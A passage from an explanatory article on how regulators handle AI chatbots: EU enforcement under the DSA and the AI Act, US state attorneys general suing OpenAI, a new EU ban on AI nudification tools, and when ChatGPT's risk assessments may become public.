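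Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. The reply has some merit, since the Commission closed a separate case against Meta at the end of November 2026 after the company promised, among other things, to make illegal content easier to report. Someone will have to check in a year or two whether the company has kept its promises.

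Enforcement of the AI Act has barely started. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information that month. Companies must hand over the requested documents, but a request is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The Commission can then test a model itself, demand changes, or fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

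In the United States, the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer-protection law. That is consistent with the new state laws on large models, which contain little about the harm to individual users at issue in those suits.

The EU has also responded to Grok's particular harm with a simpler measure, a ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether new rules of this sort are the best way forward when regulators have not vigorously enforced the ones they have. The ban has one advantage over the DSA, which is that a regulator need only show that a tool does what is forbidden, not that a risk assessment was inadequate. But lawmakers could write the ban only after the harm had become notorious. For harms that no specific ban covers yet, the duty to assess risks is still the main instrument.

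Outsiders will wait some time to see how well the law works for chatbots. Platforms send their risk reports to the Commission as soon as they finish them, but need not publish them until three months after they receive the auditor's report, as DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains. For the first group of platforms, the deadline for publication came about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, the public might not read OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT until the spring of 2028. Researchers may find out sooner, because the designation also lets approved outsiders request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using that right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.
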